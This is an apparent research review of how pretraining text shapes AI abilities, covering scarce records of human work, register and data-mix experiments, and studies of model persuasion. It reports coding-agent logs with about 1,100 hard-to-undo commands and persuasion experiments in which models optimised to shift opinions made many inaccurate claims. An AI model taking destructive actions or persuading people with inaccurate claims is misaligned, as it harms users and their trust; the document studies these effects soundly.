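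A lot of work never reaches the commit history. *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* (Titov, Grotov and colleagues, 2025) cites an older study that recorded programmers' edits as they typed and found that 37 percent of changes were never committed. Of the changes that were, 24 percent were committed without a test, so there was no test result to record.

The pull request for the repair, together with the user's report, would preserve much more: the goal, the submitted fix, the reviewer's comment, the revision and the decision to accept it. Singhal and colleagues used 216.9 billion tokens of this material, more than 13 times as much as their commit data, though much of it is surrounding code rather than a record of what people did. But as *daVinci-Dev* points out, a pull request does not record how the developer found the right files, what she read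 before editing, or how she revised her code in response to test results.

*daVinci-Dev* tried to restore some of this by rebuilding about 10 million pull requests as 68.6 billion tokens of text in which the developer finds the relevant files, reads them, and then edits. It treated the files she eventually changed as the ones she had found. The text therefore can't include the wrong file that our programmer opened, or a file that she read only to understand the problem, so every search in it succeeds at the first attempt.

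The discussion around software is also plentiful. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered about 177 million threads of issues and pull requests from the code-hosting site GitHub for *The Common Pile v0.1*, a collection of openly licensed training text, before removing projects without a suitable licence. The threads contain each comment as first posted, without later edits. The team also removed comments by bots, which is sensible for a corpus of human conversation. But bots often post the results of automated tests, so this probably discarded some of the few observations in the threads.

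Build logs have the opposite gap, because they record what the computer printed but little about the person who read it. Singhal and colleagues collected 6.5 billion tokens of these and other system logs. Most of the logs come from separate archives, so a model may read millions of error messages and fixes but rarely see an error followed by the fix someone made for it. A small, hand-picked part of the collection does pair log excerpts with a diagnosis.

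Data analysts often work in notebooks, documents that combine blocks of code, called cells, with their output. *Code Code Evolution* (2022) reports that GitHub held 4.7 million notebooks in July 2019. A notebook shows a tidied version of the work rather than its full history. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025), the number beside each cell shows only the cell's most recent place in the running order, and about 36 percent of notebooks on GitHub were not run from top to bottom.

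To measure how much a saved notebook leaves out, Titov and colleagues wrote a plug-in that logged every run of every cell. Eleven students and nine professionals used it for more than 100 hours of data analysis and machine learning. They ran 2,655 cells 9,207 times, or about three and a half times each, whereas a saved notebook would contain only the last version of each cell. After running a cell, participants ran the same cell again 39 percent of the time. About 72 percent of the changes they made between these repeat runs were to fix, debug, edit or tidy code. So the missing versions are largely corrections, which an agent would need to learn from.

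### Chats, wikis, games and videos

Outside software development, the best public record of people solving problems step by step may be the help chat. Kandpal and colleagues' dataset includes every discussion since 2004 on the public chat channels of Ubuntu, a free operating system. In a typical exchange, somebody describes a fault, tries a suggestion, pastes the new error message and gets another suggestion. The chats often include the goal and the failed attempts, but only as much as people typed, and many conversations stop before anyone says whether the last suggestion worked. Companies hold similar logs of customer support, but they have good reason not to publish them because the logs contain names, addresses and account details.

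Processing can also destroy the chronological order that the source preserved. Kandpal and colleagues arranged the answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, in the order the sites display them, with the accepted answer first and the rest ranked by votes. The solution therefore appears in the training text before earlier suggestions that did not work.

A wiki's edit history stores each saved version of an article, often with a note explaining the change, and includes mistakes that other editors reversed. It doesn't show what editors read before writing, apart from the sources they cite. Training corpora usually include only the current text of each article, so they omit even this partial record of how it was written.

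Game records come closer to a full trace than anything else people publish routinely. The record of a chess game lists every move and the result, so a reader can work out the position at any point. It leaves out the moves the players considered and rejected. Chess also has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board, so its records are a poor guide to tasks in which a person has to find out what the situation is.

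Keystroke logs and screen recordings capture work as it happens. A keystroke log includes every deletion but not what was on the screen, so it is hard to tell what the person was reacting to. A screen recording shows what was on the screen, but it is video rather than text and rarely includes a statement of what the person was trying to do.

Presenters of tutorial videos often explain the task they are doing. Kandpal and colleagues collected 1.1 million openly licensed YouTube videos, more than 470,000 hours, but kept only transcripts of the speech. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that would be about 4 billion words. When a presenter says "now click here", the transcript doesn't show what she clicked. Presenters also tend to cut their mistakes before publishing.

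| Record | Goal | Actions | Observations | Corrections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit history | Short message | Saved edits | Missing | Only if saved | Final code |
| Pull request with issue | Yes | Submitted edits | Reviewers' comments | Those made after review | Accepted or rejected |
| Build log | Missing | Automated commands | Yes | Missing | Pass or fail |
| Saved notebook | Sometimes | Last version of each cell | Output of the last run | Missing | Yes |
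| Help chat | Yes | As described by the user | As pasted by the user | Often | Sometimes |
| Wiki edit history | Short note | Saved edits | Missing | Yes, if saved | Current article |
| Game record | Set by the rules | Yes | Follow from the moves | Moves are final | Yes |
| Keystroke log | Missing | Typing | Missing | Yes | Partly |
| Screen recording | Rarely stated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
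| Transcript of a tutorial video | Yes | As spoken | As spoken | Usually cut | As spoken |

Written records preserve much more of persuasion than of long tasks. The Common Pile also contains the official record of debates in Britain's House of Commons since 1918, which includes the replies, as public forum threads do. It omits little except tone of voice and whether anyone changed their mind.

### Recordings made on purpose

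The gaps in natural records are a reason to record people deliberately. Scribe, an American company, sells a browser extension that records a customer doing a task on a website and turns the recording into a step-by-step guide for colleagues. Shen and colleagues took two months of these recordings and removed those that were not in English or had technical faults. The remaining tasks came from more than 250 web domains. A typical goal was to add a user to Salesforce, a program for managing customers. For each step, the data include the page's address, its underlying code, a description of the action, and the element the person clicked or typed into. About 10 percent of the descriptions were as uninformative as "click here", so the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite them from screenshots.

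The processed data came to about 6 billion tokens, and *Essential-Web v1.0* contains 24 trillion. The ratio is

6,000,000,000 / 24,000,000,000,000 = 0.00025,

which is 0.025 percent, or one token in 4,000. If product pages made up the same share of the larger corpus as they do of the cleaned web in the count by Wettig and colleagues, it would contain about 460 times as much text from product pages as there is in the whole Scribe collection.

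Even this comparison overstates how much human action the recordings contain, because most of the 6 billion tokens are web page code. Each training example contains a page, the earlier actions in the task, and one next action written in five lines. The pages are so long that in a quarter of the test cases, the element the person used fell outside the 32,000-token stretch that the models read. If an example averaged 20,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the collection would contain about 300,000 actions from 27,000 tasks.

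These tasks are also short, averaging 11 steps. The people who recorded them were making guides, so most presumably knew the procedure already and made few mistakes. The data therefore include goals, actions and observations, but probably few corrections. The notebook logs of Titov and colleagues are better in this respect, but they cover only 20 people. Those participants had to solve unfamiliar problems that the researchers expected to take about four hours each.

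The speed of Scribe's data collection is more encouraging for developers. At 6 billion tokens every two months, one company's browser extension would produce 240 billion tokens, or 1 percent of the 24 trillion, in less than seven years. People do plenty of work at computers, and software to record it exists. But Shen and colleagues did not release their anonymised recordings because they could still contain confidential information.

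### What developers say about scarcity

Developers who train agents report the same shortage. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, which the Chinese company Meituan published in January 2026, says that long sequences of reasoning and tool use are "extremely scarce in real-world corpora" because most of the data are ordinary language. A model fresh from pretraining, it says, has had so little training on this kind of interaction that it explores inefficiently during reinforcement learning.

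By October, developers could manufacture trajectories in large numbers, so a lack of variety had become as much of a problem as a lack of quantity. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model trained on 29 trillion tokens, says that suitable trajectories are "scarce and concentrated in a limited set of tasks and environments".

Neither statement comes with a count, and each introduces the developer's own method for making the missing data. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* also calls such trajectories rare, but Meituan researchers helped to write it, and Meituan's LongCat report uses much the same method of turning text into trajectories. These two sources are better treated as one company's opinion.

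Titov and colleagues, who study how programmers work, report that research based on detailed development logs has declined because collecting the logs now takes more complex systems, "both technically and legally". They had a new dataset to present, so they too had some reason to stress the shortage. But they work in a different field and don't need the data to train agents, which makes it more credible that the shortage is real.

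### Why so little of it reaches a training corpus

The simplest explanation is that people have no reason to write down most of their work. A programmer who opens the wrong file gains nothing by noting it, and her colleagues would not want to read about it. People publish the result because that is what others need. The largest partial records come from programming because the tools used in software projects save part of the process as a by-product. Planning a conference or closing a company's monthly accounts leaves no comparable public record.

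Records that do exist are often private, and some that used to be public are now harder to get. Stack Exchange stopped posting copies of its content to the Internet Archive in July 2024, according to Kandpal and colleagues, and its replacement system leaves out many questions that are still on the sites. The team also collected discussions from 19 million GitHub projects, but only 10 million had a licence it could accept. Developers who take a looser view of copyright will exclude fewer projects, but they still cannot crawl a company's internal systems.

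Recording people's work specifically for training data is expensive, as *daVinci-Dev* notes of expert demonstrations. As a rough estimate, if an hour of recorded office work yields 100,000 tokens, mostly text from the screen, and the worker costs $50 an hour, collecting 240 billion tokens would take 2.4 million hours and $120 million. Both assumptions could easily be several times too high or too low, but the result suggests that a large developer could afford such a collection and a university could not. Cost may therefore limit public traces more than it limits the leading laboratories' private collections.

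Companies also exchange such data without publishing them. Singhal and colleagues got a small part of their agent data from the search company Perplexity, a partner in NVIDIA's programme for developing open models.

Action traces are also hard to use in pretraining, which rewards the model for predicting every token. Many of the tokens in a trace are the computer's replies, such as file contents or error messages, which an agent does not need to produce. In later stages, developers can show the model these replies without training it to predict them. Pretraining usually isn't set up this way, and Singhal and colleagues say it is unclear how to handle the replies there. A developer with a large store of traces may therefore keep it for mid-training, and the pretraining corpus would then look the same as if the traces did not exist.

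### Logs left by coding agents

Since 2025, coding agents have provided a new source of traces, because they record their work as they go. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analyses SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. The release it uses contains 5,851 sessions from 205 projects, with 355,942 actions, or about 61 per session. Anthropic's Claude Code produced 83 percent of the sessions. The data includes the conversations with developers, the tool calls and 14,459 linked commits, so it covers the goal, the actions and much of the outcome far better than a pull request does.

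The collection is small by the standards of pretraining. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per turn, its 2.7 million turns would total less than half of the Scribe data. It also covers only software. The researchers considered two other collections to repeat their analysis outside coding, but rejected both after inspecting the records. The logs mostly record a model acting on a person's instructions, so a new model would learn more from them about how earlier models behave than about how people work. Some of that behavior is risky. About 1,100 of the actions matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents.

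SWE-chat is evidence that agent logs are now public, but not that they have entered pretraining corpora. Its open licence makes it easy for developers to use, but some will leave it out. Kandpal and colleagues, for instance, exclude text written by models that trained on unlicensed data, and they point out that this type of licence covers a collection but does not settle the rights to each document in it. The existing audits also cannot detect a recent change. The newest web pages in *Essential-Web v1.0* date from September 2024, several months before Claude Code was released.

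## Does the kind of text a model reads decide what it can do?

The kind of text a model reads partly decides what it can do, on the tests researchers have used so far. Several teams have trained small models that differ only in their training text, and these models had different scores and different strengths. One model trained only on advertisements and commercial pages averaged 39.3 percent on nine standard tests. Models of the same size averaged 44.7 percent when trained only on opinion and 45.7 percent when trained on an ordinary mix of web text. These results support the third premise of the argument from training data, that the mix of text shapes ability. But the tests are multiple choice, and none measures persuasion or long tasks.

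### One register at a time

The three scores come from Myntti and colleagues, who used their register labels to build separate training sets and trained one model on each. Every model had the same design and 1.71 billion parameters, and was trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They trained another model on a random sample of the whole collection. They used a version of the collection with duplicates removed but little other cleaning, because more cleaning might have discarded more of some registers than of others.

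They then tested every model on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, and the two ARC tests have school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage. PIQA covers physical common sense, and Social IQa covers social situations. The others are WinoGrande, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Random guessing would average about 31 percent across the nine.

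| Training text | Average accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5 |
| Full mix | 45.7 |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| How-to instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| Informational description | 43.7 |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1 |
| Spoken | 42.2 |
| News | 41.8 |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3 |
| Machine translation | 37.4 |
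| Lyrics and poems | 35.8 |

Training on the full mix of registers gave better results than training on any one register alone. Only a hybrid set did better, containing pages that the classifier had labelled as both how-to instructions and informational description.

The two registers that hold most persuasive text ranked far apart. Opinion came fourth, counting the full mix, while informational persuasion, the register of advertisements and commercial sites, came third from last. The model trained on this commercial text beat guessing by about 8 points, compared with about 15 for the full-mix model. It did poorly on every benchmark and worse than guessing on the harder ARC test. A likely reason is that product pages contain few general facts and little explanation, though the experiment doesn't test this.

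The most informative comparison is between the models trained on opinion and on how-to text, which had nearly the same average score but did well on different benchmarks. The how-to model beat almost all the others on PIQA and HellaSwag but was among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, scoring barely above chance on questions about world knowledge. The opinion model did very well on CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande. This suggests that the register of the training text affects which tasks a model is good at, as well as how good it is overall.

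Myntti and colleagues also combined the registers that had done well. Training on equal parts of hybrid pages, how-to instructions and descriptions gave an average score of 46.6 percent, the same as FineWeb, a widely used filtered corpus. Adding opinion as a fourth equal part, with the total amount of text unchanged, raised the average to 47.5. Scores rose on CommonsenseQA and, more surprisingly for text made up of reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, on MMLU. Adding narrative lowered the average slightly, to 47.2, and adding discussion forums as well lowered it to 46.4. Small models therefore seem to learn a good deal from opinionated text besides how to argue.

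The team trained only one model on each dataset, so the results don't show how much scores vary between repeat runs. A gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance, but the gap of more than 6 points between commercial text and the full mix is unlikely to be. A bigger problem is that registers differ in topic as well as style. Commercial pages are mostly about things for sale, so a model trained only on them gets little physics or history in any style.

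The choice of benchmarks also puts some registers at a disadvantage. Myntti and colleagues point out that none of the nine tests would reveal skill at poetry in the model trained on lyrics, nor would any reveal skill at selling in the model trained on advertisements.

### Searching for the best mix

Developers mix many kinds of text, so the practical question is what happens when the proportions change. Wettig and colleagues tackled it with the 512 very small models mentioned earlier. For their 24 formats, the experiment went as follows:

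1. They generated 512 random mixes, scattered around the natural proportions of the web, and trained a model of 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of each.
2. They measured each model's prediction error on the correct answers to MMLU and HellaSwag questions. Models this small would mostly guess if asked to choose an answer, but the error still shows which of them are closer.
3. They fitted a regression, in this case a large set of decision trees, that predicts the error from the 24 proportions.
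4. They searched for the mix with the lowest predicted error. No format could exceed 6.5 times its natural share, so that the corpus would not run out.
5. They trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens of the recommended mixes and tested them on nine benchmarks.

Training all 512 small models took only about 360 hours on a single high-end graphics chip. To check the regression, the team fitted it without 50 of the mixes, then used it to rank those 50. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.86 for MMLU and 0.94 for HellaSwag, where 1 is a perfect match.

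The mixes of text chosen for the two tests were very different. The mix for MMLU raised academic writing from 2.7 to 16.8 percent, and the mix for HellaSwag raised tutorials from 3.6 to 20.2 percent. Both increases were roughly sixfold, close to the permitted maximum, so an unrestricted search might have raised the shares further. Personal blogs, which hold much of the web's opinion, rose from 22.9 percent to 26.4 in the MMLU mix and 31.5 in the HellaSwag mix, but fell to 19.7 in a mix chosen for both tests.

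The team repeated the procedure for topics, then combined the two by multiplying each topic's recommended share by each format's recommended share.

| Training mix | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged corpus | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Formats chosen for MMLU | 32.0 | 56.3 | 52.2 |
| Formats chosen for HellaSwag | 31.1 | 60.6 | 52.7 |
| Formats chosen for both | 31.7 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
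| Topics chosen for both | 31.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Topics and formats chosen for both | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |

Choosing the mix of formats to suit MMLU raised the MMLU score by 1.7 points and lowered the HellaSwag score by 1.2. Choosing it to suit HellaSwag raised the HellaSwag score by 3.1 points and the MMLU score by only 0.8. These results are better evidence about kinds of text than the single-register experiment, because formats and topics overlap little in this corpus (0.10, where 1 would mean identical groupings). A mix with more tutorials will contain more about cooking and home repairs, but most of the change is in how the pages are written.

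The effects are modest. The best mix improved the average by 3 points, and an MMLU score of 32.7 is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from the kinds of text it selects. They copied the proportions of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu filter produces, but picked pages at random within each category. This recovered 84 percent of the filter's gain in a small model's average accuracy. For DCLM-fasttext, the same method recovered only 35 percent, so most of that filter's benefit depends on which pages it selects within a category. Copying only the format proportions recovered 33 percent of the gain for FineWeb-Edu and 16 percent for DCLM-fasttext.

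### What changes as models grow

Wettig and colleagues warn that their recommended mixes might not carry over to models of other sizes. The best evidence on size comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for which researchers at Apple trained more than 500 models. Training the largest took about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly ten times as many as training each of the register models.

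The Apple team ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from benchmarks and trained models on the highest-ranked ones. These models needed less than half as much computation to match the accuracy of models trained on the filtered corpus DCLM-Baseline. They improved on nine of ten tests, but their broader abilities suffered. Choosing documents to resemble 39 other benchmarks instead produced more general models, which still matched or beat models trained on the usual corpora on the original ten.

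Larger models needed less selection. With 10²⁰ operations, keeping only the top 3 percent of the text worked best. The team projected that with 10²³ operations, keeping the top 30 percent would work best. The experiments with small models may therefore exaggerate how closely a large model's abilities follow the proportions of its training text.

Removing text altogether has a different effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford deleted tokens related to an unwanted ability from pretraining data, and found that this worked better on larger models. The loss also persisted when they fine-tuned the models to try to restore the ability. This matters for the second half of the premise, that the effects of pretraining text survive later training. But the researchers acknowledge that their classifier selects tokens by the knowledge they contain, so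 the method removes facts more reliably than skills.

The two results fit together if a large model can learn from a small share of its text but not from text that is missing. Then the scarcity of action traces would matter more than the abundance of persuasive text. A large model might argue just as well if it were trained on half as many op-eds, but a model trained on almost no records of work would have little to learn from. This is a guess from experiments on other abilities, but it suggests that the argument may be stronger for action traces than for persuasive text.

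### Tracing a skill back to documents

Another approach starts from a trained model and asks which documents helped it to produce a particular answer. The exact method would be to delete one document, train the model again and see how much less probable the answer became. Doing this for millions of documents is out of the question, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. The estimated influence of a document x is

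−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. L(x, θ) is the model's prediction error on the document, and its gradient ∇L describes how training on the document would push each parameter. H measures how sharply the error on the whole training set rises when the parameters move, so dividing by it shrinks the pushes that other documents would resist. The quantity of interest, f, is usually the log-probability of the answer, and ∇f describes how it responds to each parameter. The minus sign is there because training moves parameters in the direction that reduces error. A document has a large positive influence if it pushes the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

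The best-known application to reasoning is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), which studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It estimated how much 5 million pretraining documents influenced each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

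The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For the maths problems, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero, even though many of the intermediate results occurred elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these problems instead showed how to do that type of problem, often with different numbers. For problems about the slope of a line, they included a JavaScript function that computes slopes and a textbook question on the formula. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with the others.

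Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from documents rather than looking up answers. This partly counts against the argument from training data, because a JavaScript function, though a finished artifact, helped the models work through a problem in steps. But a slope problem needs no outside information, and nothing unexpected happens halfway through, so the finding is little evidence about tasks in which an agent has to notice an error message and change its plan.

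The study's sample of 2.5 billion tokens was a small part of the training data, so the researchers could not rule out that the models relied on rare documents outside the sample. The researchers also ignored the fine-tuning the models had gone through before answering.

More recent work compares kinds of text rather than individual documents. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Capability Provenance in Language Models*, 2026) sorted Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, into categories and estimated how each influenced a model's answers to benchmark questions. On the project's website, *Capabilibara* (2026), they report that reasoning about social situations depends strongly on informal discussion, personal essays and question-and-answer pages, while ability in science and mathematics depends more on technical manuals and academic papers.

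This agrees well with the experiments that trained new models. Myntti and colleagues' opinion model did well on social questions, and the mix that Wettig and colleagues found for MMLU contained a lot of academic writing. Three methods therefore suggest similar links between kinds of text and kinds of ability. Matlin's team also tested its estimates by unlearning, which means further training to suppress what a model learned from selected text. Unlearning the categories with the most influence on an ability damaged that ability and left others intact.

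Social reasoning is the closest of these abilities to persuasion, since both depend on guessing what other people think and want. If models learn persuasion from sources similar to those for social reasoning, they may learn more of it from forum discussions and personal essays than from advertisements.

### The same sum in four formats

None of this work fully separates the form of a text from its subject. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, came much closer by using tiny models and arithmetic. They trained models of 86 million and 152 million parameters on equal parts web text and made-up calculations. The calculations came in four formats, with the same number of tokens for each. For 17 × 2 + 6, a worked example lists the result of each step in a fixed layout, a verbal procedure describes the steps in sentences, and a code trace writes them as lines of a program. The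 fourth format has only isolated facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176.

The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding. The 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying, so the models had to combine familiar operations in a new order. The team started from a 152-million-parameter model that had just begun to solve such problems and continued training it with one format deleted at a time. They repeated each run three times.

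| Deleted text | Test problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

Worked examples, verbal procedures and code traces can express the same calculation, so this result is strong evidence that form matters even when the content stays the same. However, the test questions used the layout of the worked examples, so a model no longer trained on that layout may have lost its tendency to use it rather than its ability to calculate. This ambiguity may not matter much for the argument about agents. An agent also has to produce text in a particular form, with each action followed by its result, and how-to text describing the same actions might be as poor a substitute as the verbal procedures were here.

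Lee and colleagues also found that pretraining text affects how much a model gains from later training. They trained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, then trained both on arithmetic for the same 800 steps. The model that started with code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the other solved 26. The argument depends on this kind of effect, which the experiment shows at a small scale.

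The study's rankings of individual blocks of text by influence did not carry over from one training run to another, with correlations of no more than 0.09, but its patterns for whole formats did. This suggests that claims about kinds of text deserve more trust than lists of influential documents.

### A decisive experiment

To test the third premise for persuasion and long tasks, researchers would have to change both kinds of text in pretraining and then measure both abilities. The simplest design has four models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens.

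| Persuasive text | Action traces | What the argument predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Almost none | Persuasive but unreliable at long tasks |
| Replaced | Almost none | Weak at both |
| Kept | Added | Good at both |
| Replaced | Added | Better at long tasks than at persuasion |

The last row is the most informative because its profile is the reverse of the one models have actually shown. If that model persuaded as well as the others, the abundance of persuasive text could not be why models persuade well.

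Replacing a kind of text is a better test of its effect than deleting it, because deletion also raises the share of the remaining text. When Lee and colleagues removed web text from their corpus, the share of arithmetic rose from 50 to 57 percent. The model solved 15 more problems, perhaps only because it saw more arithmetic. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, changing its weight and swapping one mixture for another are separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others. The quantity of interest here is f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w), the difference in an ability f between models trained on a new mixture w′ and an old mixture w.

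The replacement text should keep the facts of the original but change its purpose. For example, a language model could rewrite op-eds as reference articles. Since rewriting also changes the style, the comparison model should be trained on op-eds that have also been rewritten by a language model but kept as op-eds. Models trained without action traces should get guides to the same tasks, along with the finished results, so that all four models are trained on the same facts.

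Removing persuasion completely would be difficult. If sales text made up 5 percent of a trillion tokens and a classifier found 90 percent of it, about 5 billion tokens would remain. Persuasive passages also appear in other kinds of documents. Matlin's team describes a similar difficulty in an experiment on toxic language by Coalson and colleagues. Deleting the 10 percent of documents estimated to influence toxicity most reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Deleting half of all documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising particular tokens during training worked much better, so an experiment on persuasion might also have to target parts of documents rather than whole ones.

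Researchers would then give all four models identical post-training and measure each model's time horizon and how far it shifts people's opinions in conversation. They should also count the factual claims in each conversation, because Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of AI's advantage over debaters to the amount of information it delivers. General benchmarks would show whether a model trained without persuasive text had lost specific abilities or become worse at everything.

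*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) recommends testing the abilities a model may have derived from the removed text, using tasks unlike that text, and comparing the results with those of a model retrained without it. This is a useful standard for studying persuasive text, because a model that no longer writes convincing advertisements might still win an argument about bus fares.

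The main practical obstacle is model size. The models in the register and mixing experiments are too small to complete long tasks whatever text they are trained on, so every version would fail and we would learn nothing from comparing them. A model of 7 billion parameters could at least attempt short tasks with tools. Training one on a trillion tokens would take about 170 times as much computation as one of the larger models of Wettig and colleagues, which needed 183 hours on one chip. Four models with three runs each would therefore take about 370,000 chip-hours, or around $900,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour, before the cost of post-training and of paying participants. Few university groups could afford this, though a large company easily could.

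Researchers have already run parts of the experiment. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports on a model fine-tuned on persuasive examples after earlier training on conspiracy material. It changed people's attitudes 73 percent more than the same model without the persuasive examples. This is a direct effect of training text on persuasion, but it comes from fine-tuning, which uses examples chosen to teach one behaviour. The comparison model also wasn't trained on an equal amount of neutral text, so some of the gain may have come from the additional training rather than the persuasive examples.

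## Does a model become persuasive by reading persuasive text?

A model probably becomes persuasive in part by reading persuasive text. Models trained only with pretraining and a small set of general instructions write arguments about as persuasive as human-written ones, so pretraining must supply much of the ability. However, nobody has yet varied the amount of persuasive text in pretraining. The largest experiments link persuasion to the number of facts a model brings up, and a model could learn those facts from reference works as well as from op-eds. A model can also learn little from the web about which arguments succeed, because web pages rarely record whether a reader's mind changed.

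### Measuring a change of mind

A text can be persuasive in style without persuading anyone. For *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, people compared 2,697 pairs of short texts and judged which used more persuasive language, which is a measure of style alone. Most of the experiments below measure the effect on readers instead. People rate their agreement with a statement, such as "Buses should be free", on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign them to a persuasive message or conversation, or to a control group, and then ask everyone for a second rating. The persuasive effect is

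(mean second rating of the persuaded group) − (mean second rating of the control group),

usually with an adjustment for the first ratings, which makes the estimate more precise. If both groups start at 50 and finish at 61 and 52, the effect is 9 points.

The control group is necessary because people's answers can change for reasons other than the arguments they read. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, answers moved by 0.056 on the study's scale among people who read a neutral text and by 0.055 among people who read arguments by GPT-4. Without the control group, the second shift could have been mistaken for an effect of GPT-4's arguments.

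The same correction makes the study's main result look larger. Attitudes moved by 0.103 among people who read texts by the model trained on conspiracy material, and by 0.178 when that model had also been trained on persuasive arguments. This is the 73 percent increase mentioned earlier. Subtracting the control group's drift leaves 0.046 and 0.122, so the persuasive training multiplied the effect by about 2.6.

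### What raised persuasiveness in 2025

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of what makes models persuasive. It consists of three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Most participants had a written conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

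Talking with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

The team varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
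| Reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much pretraining computation | 1.6 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Larger models were more persuasive, but size did not have the largest effect. The two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training, differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points that the team's trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. Personalisation had even less effect than size. The researchers tried three methods, all using participants' attitudes and reasons and two also using their demographic details, and none added more than a point.

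The team also tested two kinds of training aimed at persuasion. In the first, they fine-tuned two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no clear difference. In the second, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of the smaller Llama from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Overall, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent.

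Although the researchers class the second method as post-training, the reward model did not change Llama's parameters. Llama could already write the more persuasive replies, but it did not reliably produce them first. The reward model added information about which replies work on people. Imitating successful conversations added almost nothing. That result is only weak evidence about web text, because language models had written the persuader's side of those conversations, and human op-eds might contain techniques that the models lacked.

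Instructions made almost as much difference. Each model received one of eight prompts, most of them based on a theory of persuasion. The prompt that emphasised facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points from just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than this basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the other person's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by listening at length to their views.

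### More facts, and less accurate ones

To find out why the factual prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, a quantity they call information density. GPT-4o found 466,769 claims, and a version of it with web search rated the accuracy of each. Two professional fact-checkers examined 198 of the messages. Their claim counts correlated with the software's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84.

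Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the factual prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Differences in information density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75 percent among commercial models.

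These figures are strong evidence that facts matter, but other causes are possible. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from selecting replies that were better in some other way, perhaps because their facts suited the listener's doubts.

More claims also meant more errors. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were rated accurate, but with the factual prompt, the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 percent for the March version of GPT-4o, and from 70 to 56 percent for GPT-4.5 in the second experiment. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones.

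Telling the larger Llama model to use invented information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not increase its persuasive effect, so making things up did not seem to help by itself. But the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, which moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, made 22 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of those claims were inaccurate.

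### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

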